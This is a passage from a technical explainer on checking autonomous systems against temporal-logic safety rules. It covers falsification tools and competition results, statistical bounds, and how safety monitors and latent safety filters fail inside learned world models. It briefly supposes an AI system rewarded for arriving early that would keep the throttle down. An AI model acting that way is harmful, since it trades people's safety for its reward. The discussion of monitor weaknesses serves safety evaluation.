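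Recorded driving is a poor substitute for asking that question. The regulator analysed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Only 5 involved a collision with a pedestrian, so a mining program would have had very little to learn from.

Analysts can examine a car's commands one by one because it has only a few, such as steer, brake, accelerate and pull over. An AI system that can write and run its own programs has no such short list. Analysts could still examine a broad command such as "run a program", but whether it is dangerous depends almost entirely on the program.

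## How do falsification tools search for violations, and how well do they do?

Once engineers trust a formula, they still need to know whether their system satisfies it. Proving this is usually too hard, so they use falsification, a search for inputs that make the system violate the formula. Falsification requires only a system that a computer can run many times. The mining loops described earlier use the same search to find counterexamples.

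### One search, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a simulated car ever passes within 2 metres of a pedestrian, which would violate "always (d ≥ 2)".

1. The tester describes each test by a few numbers and gives each number a range. Here the pedestrian steps out 10 to 60 metres ahead of the car and walks at 0.5 to 2 metres per second.
2. The program picks a value for each number and runs the simulation.
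3. A monitor computes the robustness of the resulting trajectory.
4. If the robustness is below zero, the program reports the input and stops. Otherwise an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose new values, and the program returns to step 2.

The first try, at 40 metres and 1 metre per second, might score 6. Moving the pedestrian to 30 metres might lower the score to 2.5, and raising the walking speed to 1.5 might lower it to 1.1. At 25 metres the score might be −0.3, which gives the tester a concrete failure to replay. With yes-or-no verdicts, the first three tries would all have passed, and the results would not have guided the program to move the pedestrian closer.

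An input that changes over time takes more numbers to describe than a constant one. For example, the tester can split a throttle signal into steps and let the program choose the height of each. The search can then find only violations that signals of this form can cause.

The format of the inputs can greatly affect whether a search tool finds a violation. One standard test rule is that a simulated car with an automatic transmission stays below 120 miles per hour for 20 seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the tool Breach in which three numbers set the throttle levels and two set the brake levels, at adjustable times. Breach broke the rule in all 50 attempts, after 11 simulations each time. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) lists its results for a fixed format in which the pedals could change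 only every 5 seconds. Breach found no violation in any of 50 attempts, with up to 300 simulations in each.

### Choosing the next input

The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Simulated annealing starts from one input and changes it at random. It keeps every change that lowers the robustness. To escape local minima, it also occasionally keeps a change that raises the robustness, but less often as the search goes on. S-TaLiRo, one of the oldest tools, offers this method among others. ATheNA builds on S-TaLiRo and adds a second score that an engineer writes by hand.

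Breach's standard strategy in the competition was simpler. It first tried up to 64 extreme inputs, such as full throttle with no brake, then spread more tries evenly over the remaining possibilities until it reached 100. It then searched locally around the most promising ones. FalStar also starts with extreme values and few changes over time, and tries finer inputs only if those fail.

Evolutionary search works with a batch of inputs at a time. The version in the tool ForeSee draws a batch from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness. Bayesian optimisation uses fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model that estimates the robustness of untried inputs and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries an input where the estimate is low or the uncertainty is large. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, includes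 two methods of this kind.

When one simulation takes hours, running even a few hundred is impractical. ARIsTEO therefore uses a few runs to fit a surrogate, a rough model that runs much faster, and searches for violations in the surrogate. If it finds one, it runs the same input on the original simulator. If the violation doesn't occur there, it uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again. FReaK uses a linear model as its surrogate, so a solver can directly compute the trajectory with the lowest robustness.

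All these methods treat the simulator as a black box. The tool zlscheck instead differentiates through the simulation to calculate how each input number affects the robustness, then changes the inputs accordingly. On the 120-mile-per-hour rule with the fixed pedal format, it needed 2.3 simulations on average, compared with 170 for S-TaLiRo. But its developers had to rewrite every test system by hand in another programming language. A learned world model would usually not need rewriting, because neural networks are already differentiable.

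### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools in ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" for testing and verifying systems that combine software with physical processes. Teams run their own tools and submit the rule-breaking inputs they find, and an organiser replays those inputs to check them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tools. Each tool had ten attempts to break each rule, generally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

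The table shows four of the rules, with inputs in the fixed format. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Rule | Random search | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | Part-X (in Ψ-TaLiRo) | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 7 (52) | 10 (7) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
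| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 10 (308) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| In a line of five cars, the last gap stays at 8 or more for 5 s, starting at least once in every 30 s | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 0 | 8 (44) | no result |

Random search did surprisingly well on the second and third rules. It broke the second about as quickly as most of the guided tools did, and it broke the third more reliably than ARIsTEO. But it never broke the first rule, probably because breaking it requires pressing the throttle hard and leaving the brake alone for most of the 20 seconds. Eight numbers describe the pedals over that time. If all eight had to be in the most extreme tenth of their ranges, only one random input in 100 million would qualify. A program that tries only the minimum and maximum of each number has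 256 combinations to check.

The two tools from 2026 have the most striking results. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs one step at a time while the simulation runs, so it can react to what the system has done so far. Its reward depends on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation. With only 100 simulations per attempt, it found a violation in at least eight of ten attempts on every rule in the table.

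GLLMPro gives the formula, the signal names and the scores so far to the language model GPT-5, which proposes inputs. In every attempt, GLLMPro found an input that broke the speed limit in the first simulation. Knowing what a throttle does is enough to guess such an input, and GPT-5 may also have seen this well-known test system in its training data. GLLMPro had no such advantage on a rule that the car must stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. There it needed 161 simulations on average, while random search needed 48.

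Two rules were not broken by any tool that tried them in 2026. One requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 for 5 seconds. The other concerns a small neural network, one of five that researchers generated for the competition, and no tool had broken that rule in 2025 either. FReaK did break the condenser rule in 2025, in all ten attempts with freely chosen inputs (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*), but its team didn't take part in 2026.

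The organisers name no winner, and the results don't justify naming one. Some teams tuned their tools separately for each rule, and ATheNA's engineers studied the test systems' inner workings to write their scoring functions. Counting simulations also leaves out the time a tool spends on training or on queries to a language model. Ten attempts is also a small sample. ForeSee found violations of the speed limit in five of ten attempts in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026, with the same described settings, and that difference could easily be chance.

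### How the competition changed

In 2019 only four tools took part, with 50 attempts per rule and 300 simulations per attempt. The later change to ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each gives tools a better chance on hard rules but makes their success rates less precise. The rules have changed too. The gap rule in the table originally required the gap to last 20 seconds instead of 5, so its results from different years aren't comparable.

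Until 2021 the organisers accepted each team's results without checking them. That year they replayed the submitted inputs and found configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. Some reported violations still disappear when an organiser replays them. This can happen with FalCAuN, for example, because it checks a simplified version of the system that ignores much of what happens between sampled moments. The checker has also rejected valid inputs from ARIsTEO, because a file had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, a value the rules didn't allow.

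Surrogates have become more common, with ARIsTEO joining in 2020, FlexiFal in 2023 and FReaK in 2024. FReaK's results in 2025 were among the best so far. With the fixed format, it found violations of the speed limit in 4.5 simulations on average. It also found violations of the gap rule in all ten attempts, using about 1,350 simulations each time.

### Why searches stall

Robustness can guide a search only if small changes to the input change the score. "Always" takes its score from the worst moment, so changing the input has no effect on the score unless it changes the worst moment. Rules about gears, which also slowed the mining loop, are harder still because most small changes to the throttle don't affect when the car shifts. For the rules about first and fourth gear, ATheNA's engineers gave robustness a weight of zero and relied on their own score, which for first gear pushed the first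 three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent. With the fixed input format, this approach took 86 simulations on average to break the first-gear rule, while random search took about 20.

Mixed units can send a search in the wrong direction. Breaking the third rule in the table requires an engine speed that stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute and a car that nevertheless exceeds 50 miles per hour within 8 seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers, the highest engine speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the highest road speed. Compare two inputs:

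| | Highest engine speed | Highest road speed in 8 s | Robustness | Robustness after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3,400 | 45 | max(400, 5) = 400 | max(0.08, 0.03) = 0.08 |
| Input B | 3,300 | 20 | max(300, 30) = 300 | max(0.06, 0.20) = 0.20 |

An optimiser would choose B because its robustness is lower, although B is 30 miles per hour short of the required speed and A is only 5 short. The last column shows robustness after the usual rescaling, which divides engine speeds by 5,000 and road speeds by 150 and reverses the order of A and B.

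ForeSee avoids comparing revolutions with miles per hour by using numbers for one part of the formula at a time and true-or-false verdicts for the others. It treats the parts as branches of a tree and chooses between them with a bandit method, which scores each branch on its results so far and adds a bonus if the program has rarely tried it. On the third rule, ForeSee needed about half as many simulations as random search. But in all ten attempts it failed to break another rule about the line of cars, which random search broke in about 12 simulations.

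A long list of rules joined by "and" causes a related problem. Breaking any one rule violates the whole list, but the minimum score shows only the rule currently closest to failing, and a different one may be easier to break. ConBO-LS, the other method in Ψ-TaLiRo, also uses how the individual rules' scores relate to each other. It concentrates on a promising subset and, once it has broken a rule, continues with the others.

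Switches inside a system can make the robustness change abruptly. A slightly higher throttle setting may delay a gear change and produce a very different trajectory, which misleads any method that relies on similar inputs having similar scores. Part-X therefore divides the input space into regions and fits a separate statistical model to each. For rules about gears, zlscheck searches without using the formula. It repeatedly picks one of the system's possible switches at random and steers the simulation towards triggering it. With freely chosen inputs, zlscheck needed 3.5 simulations on average to find a violation of the first-gear rule, compared with 27 for S-TaLiRo.

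### Generating dangerous traffic

Tests of automated cars need dangerous situations that recorded traffic rarely contains. The formula usually describes the danger, such as another car cutting in at a short gap, and the program searches for traffic that satisfies it. The crash also has to be avoidable, because testers learn little about the car from a crash that no driver could have prevented.

The November 2026 method of Zeng and colleagues, in which a language model drafts the STL description, deals with a conflict between these two aims. When one program adjusts all the vehicles together, one part of the formula requires the attacking car to cut in closely, while another requires the car under test to keep its distance. The program can satisfy the second part by moving the attacker away, which cancels the attack. Or it may aim the attack at a car that is already braking to avoid it, so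 that the attacker adjusts to the other car's response. In one of their examples, the attacker cut in closely and braked to a standstill, causing a collision for any driver who hadn't reacted in advance.

They therefore give each clause a role, which specifies the one vehicle the clause may change and the vehicles whose movements it may use. The program starts from realistic traffic, usually produced by a trained generator, and looks for the smallest change that satisfies the clauses. It first computes the attack against a car that doesn't react. It then fixes the attacker's path and computes a response, which can't begin until the attack is visible. A monitor accepts the result only if it satisfies the original formula.

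Zeng and colleagues judged the scenarios independently of the formulas and found that the share of valid ones was 14 percentage points higher than for a conventional method they had tuned separately for each scenario type. Trained driving programs failed more often in the generated scenarios than in the original traffic, and further training on the scenarios reduced one program's failures in critical situations. The size of this improvement depended on the following time that the computed response left behind the attacker. One number in an STL clause set that time, so whoever writes the clause also decides how cautiously the retrained car drives.

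### What a failed search proves

Random testing can support a statistical claim even when it finds no violations. If a fraction p of all runs would violate the rule, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000 this is about 5 per cent, which is why the 3,000 clean runs in the earlier example gave 95 per cent confidence. In general, n clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that p is below roughly 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

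Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if an automated car drives a million miles without needing a test driver to step in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that their estimate might stop being true if human drivers became used to automated cars and drove more aggressively around them.

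The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. In the 2026 competition, random search made ten attempts to violate the 120-mile-per-hour rule. If each used its full allowance, that is 15,000 runs without a violation, which puts the rate below about 0.02 per cent for a driver who sets the pedals at random. GPT-5 needed only one try to find a violation. The bound does not cover a driver in a hurry, or an AI system rewarded for arriving early, because either is much more likely to keep the throttle down.

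A guided search doesn't give even this kind of bound. It chooses each input based on earlier results, so its runs are not independent samples of the inputs the system will receive in use. A long search that finds no violation is some evidence of safety, especially if the same tool has found violations in similar systems, but nobody knows how to turn that evidence into a probability.

Part-X tries to address this problem by estimating what share of the input space leads to violations, with 95 per cent confidence limits, but its results so far are not reassuring. It found no violation of the gap rule in ten attempts and gave an upper limit of zero, yet CRLFal found violations of the same rule in eight of its ten attempts. On another rule about the line of cars, Part-X gave an upper limit of zero even though it had found violations in all ten of its attempts. That limit must be too low if robustness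 changes smoothly near a violation, because then slightly different inputs also break the rule.

### Searching compared with proving

Dalrymple and colleagues place automated search, which software testers call fuzzing, only about halfway up their scale for verifiers. To reach the levels they want for a strong guarantee, a verifier has to establish something about untested inputs.

Reachability analysis follows sets of states instead of single trajectories. Suppose a car is between 30 and 32 metres from a pedestrian and its speed is between 9 and 11 metres per second. If it holds its speed for a second, the distance will be between 19 and 23 metres. The program repeats such steps, and each new set has to cover every state the system could be in. If no set includes a distance below 2 metres, the model contains no violation within the period covered. But the sets are usually larger than necessary,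 so a set that includes such a distance may be a false alarm.

A proof can cover unlimited time and every starting value at once. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared towards a person who is standing still. Let d be its distance from the person and v its speed, so its stopping distance is v²/10. As the car brakes, d and v²/10 both fall at the rate v, so d − v²/10 stays constant. If this difference is at least 2 metres when braking begins, the car stops at least 2 metres from the person, whatever its initial speed, because the difference equals d once v is zero. Anyone can check this argument without running a simulation. Abate, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that theorem provers often rely on conditions of this type, which ensure that a system stays inside a safe region once it is there.

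Both methods need equations for the system, and both can fail to reach an answer because the problem is undecidable in general. The test problems are also small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers six tools and seven benchmark problems for nonlinear systems. A falsification tool can instead run on anything that produces a trajectory, including a large neural network, so it is the method most likely to be available for a learned world model.

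When the search runs on a learned world model, however, a violation it finds may be a model error. Because the search looks for low robustness, it may favor inputs for which the model wrongly predicts a disaster. ARIsTEO and FlexiFal have the same problem with their surrogates, and solve it by rerunning each suspicious input on the original simulator. If the world model replaces the real world, the equivalent check is to try the action in the real world, which a tester wants to avoid when the model predicts that someone will get hurt. The opposite error is harder to notice, because if the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, the search doesn't flag that action for checking.

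## Can a formula be evaluated inside a learned world model?

A monitor for "always (d ≥ 2)" needs a value of d at every moment. A conventional simulator tracks positions, so a program can calculate d from them. A learned world model that works from camera images usually compresses each image into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and predicts how the vector will change after an action. None of these numbers is labelled as a distance, so using the formula first requires connecting d to something in the vector, a step researchers call grounding.

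The problem does not arise if the world model predicts named quantities. In *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026), a simulated robot arm carries a can to a box under the STL rule that the can always stays within 5 degrees of upright. The arm's control program starts from random actions and refines them in steps. At each step, a learned world model predicts the can's orientation, a monitor computes the robustness, and the program adjusts the actions to raise it. Over 50 runs, this guidance cut the share that broke the rule from 84 to 4 per cent, and every run still delivered the can. Choosing the best of several unguided proposals only cut the share to 82 per cent. The method needed no grounding because the model's state already included the can's orientation, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate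 from images.

### Rules about what a detector reports

An object detector can extract named quantities from images. It is a network that draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. If a world model predicts video, a detector can also run on the predicted frames.

Perception logics handle a changing number of objects by adding "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object in this frame", along with ways to compare objects between frames. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for one of these logics and tests it on a detector's output in a driving simulator. One rule requires that if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and isn't near the edge of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7. Another requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to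 overlap by at least 30 per cent. With ten objects in view, checking either rule took less than a millisecond per frame, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects a formula compares at once.

In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) illustrate the need for such rules with a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing her classification and so failed to predict her path. Their logic can require every new object to have a class within 1 second and then keep it. In one sequence from a widely used dataset, a detector changed an object's label from cyclist to pedestrian within three frames. They found inconsistencies even in the human-checked labels of public driving datasets.

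These rules are easier to check because they often don't require knowing what was really on the road. But they test only whether the detector's outputs are consistent, so a detector that labels a pedestrian as a shrub in every frame passes. One that never detects her also passes, because "for every object" covers only the objects the detector reported. A perfect detector can also violate the first of Balakrishnan and colleagues' rules when someone steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image.

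### Reading positions from the vector

When a world model predicts only vectors, researchers can train a probe, a small model that estimates a named quantity from those vectors. Training the probe requires examples with known values of that quantity. A monitor can then treat the probe's output like a sensor reading.

A probe that is accurate on vectors made from real images may still fail on predicted ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if its vectors preserve the state of the environment and if encoding the old image and predicting the effect of an action gives the same vector as taking the action and encoding the new image. They found that a system's reward on its task doesn't show whether its world model is faithful, so a robot that does its job well may still have a model that can't be used to evaluate a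 formula about distance.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how such errors affect a robot's compliance with rules. Their simulated arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide, to a goal on the opposite side. The centre cell is normally forbidden. The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. A learned world model predicts the vector that each push would produce, and a probe uses that vector to estimate where the cube would end up.

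The rules use a defeasible deontic logic rather than STL, to handle exceptions and duties that arise after a breach. When a sign turns yellow, the arm must first take the cube to a yellow cell. If the cube has already crossed the centre, the sign then turns red, which stops the arm. Otherwise it turns green, which opens the centre. If the cube is in the centre illegally, the arm must push it out. The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes and discards any push that it predicts will break a rule. It carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, then plans again.

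The cube stayed out of forbidden cells in 64.7 per cent of 400 episodes, compared with about 11 per cent for a planner that ignored the rules. When Waldner and colleagues gave the rule-following planner the true positions, the figure rose to 93 per cent, so perception and prediction errors account for most of the failures. The experiment doesn't separate the world model's errors from the probe's.

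Another planner penalised each violation by the equivalent of half a cell of progress towards the goal. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of episodes, compared with 66 per cent for the planner that discarded illegal pushes, but it kept out of the centre in only 45 per cent. A temporal formula is meant to prevent this trade-off between progress and safety.

Half of the predicted positions were within 1.9 centimetres of the true one, but one in ten was off by more than 6.7 centimetres (half a cell), and one in a hundred by more than 19 centimetres, which is wider than a cell. If the errors on different pushes were independent, five pushes would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one error of more than half a cell.

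Adding a safety margin, by having the planner treat the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side, raised obedience substantially, to 88.7 per cent. More episodes also reached the goal, because a breach can turn the sign red and stop the arm. The equivalent in STL would be to require a robustness of at least 4 centimetres instead of 0. Neither version protects against the rare 19-centimetre errors, and a margin that large would leave the cube almost no room to move.

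Misperception also triggered duties that didn't apply. The rule about pushing the cube out of the centre took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so the arm had to correct a violation it hadn't committed. An obedience rate doesn't measure these unnecessary corrections, which could be serious if the correction were something like an emergency stop on a motorway.

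### One rule, four readings

Even with perfect perception, "stay out of the centre cell" leaves open what counts as being in it. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same 400 episodes under four readings of this one rule:

| What must stay out of the cell | During the whole movement | Only when the cube is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

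The spread of 32 percentage points is larger than the gap between true and estimated positions. A legislator who wrote "stay out" would probably not have considered any of this, and an engineer could choose the reading that makes the system look best without breaking the letter of the rule. The planner would also have behaved differently if it had enforced another reading, and rescoring can't show how.

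The bottom row also shows the sampling problem from the robustness calculations. In almost 18 per cent of episodes, part of the cube crossed the forbidden cell only during a push, between the images the planner received.

The named facts did make the system easy to inspect and change. A log recorded which rule applied at each decision and which facts triggered it, so the researchers could tell a perception error from a reasoning error. They could also add a rule mid-episode without retraining. After they required the cube to return to its starting cell, it did so in 329 of 400 episodes. Applying the rules took about 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push.

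### Predicates made from reference images

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) builds predicates from reference images instead of named quantities. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an engineer supplies images of the thing to reach or avoid, and a pretrained network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding. The predicate is true if the vector for the current camera image is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference vector. Its robustness is the threshold minus the distance, and the usual minimum and maximum rules then give the robustness of the whole formula. ETL's "always" and "eventually" don't have deadlines like STL's, although a monitor can limit how far ahead it evaluates them.

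In one example, the reference images show a robot gripper that isn't holding anything, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four moments the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Subtracting them from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and about −0.02, so "always not holding" fails at the fourth moment, when the gripper closes on an object. The −0.02 isn't in a physical unit such as centimetres, so it doesn't measure how far the gripper would have to move to change the verdict.

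The monitor's accuracy depends on the threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways. Both require trajectories with known correct answers. One maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported events that are real) with recall (the share of real events that the monitor reports). The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed events. For each calibration trajectory, a program finds the largest distance at which the event was happening. With 40 trajectories and a target of 90 per cent, it sorts these distances and takes the 37th smallest as the threshold. The monitor then has at least a 90 per cent chance of reporting every moment of the event in a new trajectory of the same kind.

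They first tested ETL on a simulated car with known positions, using the encoder of a world model trained for a similar navigation task. F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85. The results for the goal and for a danger zone around an obstacle were:

| | Precision and recall, best F1 | Precision and recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0.87 and 0.83 | 0.79 and 0.93 |
| In the danger zone | 0.69 and 0.94 | 0.70 and 0.92 |

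The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93, and Kapoor and colleagues present it as the safer choice for that reason. But missing an arrival at the goal does little harm, while falsely reporting one could approve a robot that stopped short. For the danger zone, recall was slightly lower with the conformal threshold than with the ordinary one. The monitor's verdicts on the danger zone matched the truth in 96.5 per cent of frames, but a monitor that never reported danger would have been right in roughly 93 per cent, because the car was rarely in the zone.

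ETL also did well on recordings of real robot arms. Across five multi-phase tasks, its mean F1 score for recognising the phases was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answered questions about the images. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how ETL would compare with the best models of 2026. On the task with the most phases, Qwen2-VL-2B scored higher, at 0.585 against 0.531. In simulated manipulation tasks, ETL averaged 0.817, only slightly ahead of the better of two other embedding-based methods, which averaged 0.790.

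In a separate test on 15 real recordings, the reference image for "released" worked badly, because a gripper that has just released an object looks much like one that is about to pick it up. The predicate had perfect recall but a precision of 0.16, and it was correct in only 16 per cent of frames, so it must have been evaluated as true almost all the time. The monitor still scored 100 per cent for detecting that the robot first held the object and later released it, because every recording contained that sequence and a predicate that is nearly always true will also be true after the grasp. A correct verdict on a temporal formula is therefore weak evidence that its predicates work.

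Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't fully interpret the predicates, and that performance depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant situations. Their tests used images from a camera or simulator, so it is still an open question how ETL performs on vectors a world model predicts several steps ahead.

### Safety filters on the vector

A latent safety filter also applies its predicate directly to the vector, but learns that predicate from many labelled examples. ("Latent" refers to the model's internal vectors.) The basic design is in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), and its appeal is that it can cover failures such as spilling a drink, which are easy to recognise and hard to define. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a function l(z) that is negative when the vector z represents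 a failure. A second function, V, looks ahead:

*V(z) = min(l(z), the highest V(z′) that any available action can achieve)*

Here z′ is the vector that the world model predicts after the action. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that V is the lowest future value of l if the system acts as safely as possible, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. In STL terms, V is the highest robustness of "always (l ≥ 0)" that the system can still achieve.

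This deals with harm that occurs just after a prediction ends. The car that was still 30 metres from a person but could no longer stop in time would have a negative V. A designer who uses plain STL has to work out the stopping distance by hand, whereas a filter learns the equivalent through training in the world model. In use, the filter allows an action if V stays above a threshold and otherwise substitutes the safest action it has learned.

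The filter handles only one type of formula. A deadline or a required order of events would need timers or other memory in the state. V is also an approximation, because calculating it exactly is intractable for a long vector, such as the 544 numbers used in one case.

Filters fail when the vector lacks the relevant information. A hot pan may look the same as a cold one on camera, and no classifier can recover a temperature that the encoder never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies tasks involving heat, such as melting wax, and trains the classifier and world model together, which should make the vectors retain what matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares this joint training with adding a classifier to a finished world model and with training a separate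 encoder on the safety labels alone. It also warns that a certificate for the vectors doesn't automatically apply to the real system.

Learned world models also fail in unfamiliar situations. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model's predictions can be too optimistic outside its training data, and a safety filter may then miss even kinds of failure it was trained on. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that a verifier track the model's error during learning and mark such routes as uncertified, but this is a research agenda rather than a working system.

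*AnySafe* (2025) combines a filter with the idea behind ETL. While the system is running, users give an example of what to avoid, and the filter treats any vector sufficiently similar to that example as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues took the encoder for their navigation test from this project.

### World models built from named concepts

Researchers can also avoid the problem by building the world model out of named concepts from the start. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues did this for two grid games in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026). Each number in their model's state is the degree to which a statement such as "there is lava in this cell" is true. A neural network estimates these numbers from an image, and hand-written temporal-logic rules determine what happens next. The network learns without labels for individual cells, using only the rules and a few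 facts about each game, such as whether the player ever stepped on lava.

Training ran into the same problem of vacuous satisfaction that human authors face. For example, one rule says that if the player tries to move right and stays put, there must be a wall on the right. The network could satisfy this rule by detecting no player at all. Andreoni and colleagues had to stop training from changing the "if" part of such rules. The network also learned nothing useful with the minimum and maximum operations that STL uses, because these pass a learning signal to only one value at a time. It succeeded when they used products instead.

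With the right training, the network recognised the concepts almost perfectly. A probe on an ordinary neural world model was just as accurate on single images, but its accuracy fell as that model predicted further ahead. The concept model stayed accurate because its rules for the next state were exactly right. When the researchers changed a door so that it opened and closed at every step, they only had to replace the concept model's rule for the door. The concept model then solved 95 per cent of the puzzles, while the neural model, which could not be given the new rule, solved 7 per cent.

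But someone had to know every rule of the game in advance, and the games were deterministic and fully visible. In a kitchen or a hospital, a learned world model is supposed to supply the rules for what happens next. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns both its true-or-false predicates and the effects of actions from images, then searches for the shortest plan. That removes the need for hand-written rules, but a person would still have to find out what a learned predicate means before using it in a safety rule.

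### Named predicates or vectors?

Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications that combine logic with uninterpreted neural components at level 4 of 7, one level above hand-written rules for limited properties. ETL, the safety filters and Waldner and colleagues' probes belong at level 4. So does the concept model, since a neural network decides whether each concept is present. Asking a vision-language model whether a robot behaved well is closer to level 2, where a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A neural predicate ranks above a hand-written one because it could cover concepts nobody can define, even though it may be much less reliable.

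The best argument for vector predicates is that they don't need a list of concepts. An approach based on named concepts needs a new probe or detector, with new training data, for each concept added to the rules. With ETL, an engineer who wants a robot to avoid fire can supply pictures of fire instead. This saves less work than it appears to, because choosing a trustworthy threshold still requires trajectories labeled with when the event occurred.

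Waldner and colleagues object that ETL "shifts the grounding problem rather than removing it". That seems right, but names don't remove the problem either. More than half of their arm's repair duties began with a false statement about the cube's location that looked clear in the log.

Named predicates let an auditor measure errors by comparing a probe's position estimates with the true positions. If one in ten is off by more than 6.7 centimetres, the auditor can decide how large a safety margin to require. A legislator can argue about whether "in the cell" means the centre of the cube or all of it. A vector predicate gives only a distance from a picture, such as 0.427, so an auditor can count how often the verdict is wrong but has no physical margin to adjust. Named predicates are therefore the better basis for a safety constraint on anything people can measure, such as position, speed or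 temperature. Vector predicates are more useful as additional alarms for things like smoke or spilled liquid, which have a distinctive appearance but no obvious formula. Neither kind helps much with a harm that has no agreed measure and doesn't show up in an image, such as a patient being talked out of a treatment they need.

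## What does a good verdict in the model say about the real world?

Suppose a world model predicts that a car will pass a pedestrian at 2.5 metres, so the rule "always (d ≥ 2)" has a robustness of 0.5. If the predicted distance is never off by more than 0.4 metres, the real car stays at least 2.1 metres away, and the perturbation theorem guarantees that it satisfies the rule too. If the prediction can be off by 0.6 metres, the car may pass at 1.9 metres and break the rule. Using the theorem this way requires a limit on the error at every moment of the prediction.

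Such limits are hard to find because errors grow over time. If the model gets the pedestrian's walking speed wrong by 0.2 metres per second, the predicted position is off by 0.4 metres after 2 seconds and by 0.6 after 3, so a margin of 0.5 metres covers the error for only 2.5 seconds. A few errors can also be much larger than the rest. In Waldner and colleagues' experiment, one predicted position in a hundred was off by at least ten times the median error, and a margin that large would have left the cube almost no room to move.

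### Conformance between a model and a machine

Engineers faced this problem long before learned world models, because they often design a controller on a simple model and then build a machine that behaves slightly differently. They call the closeness of the two "conformance". Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it in time and space. Two trajectories are (τ, ε)-close if, at every moment, each one's value is within ε of a value the other takes less than τ earlier or later. To test conformance, they use the falsification tool S-TaLiRo to search for an input that, when given to both the model and the machine, makes their outputs diverge.

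Abbas and colleagues argue that a machine can satisfy every formula and still do something unwanted, because engineers leave much of a complex system's behaviour unspecified. Testing the machine directly against the formulas would miss such behaviour. If the machine stays close to a model that engineers trust, its unspecified behaviour is probably acceptable too.

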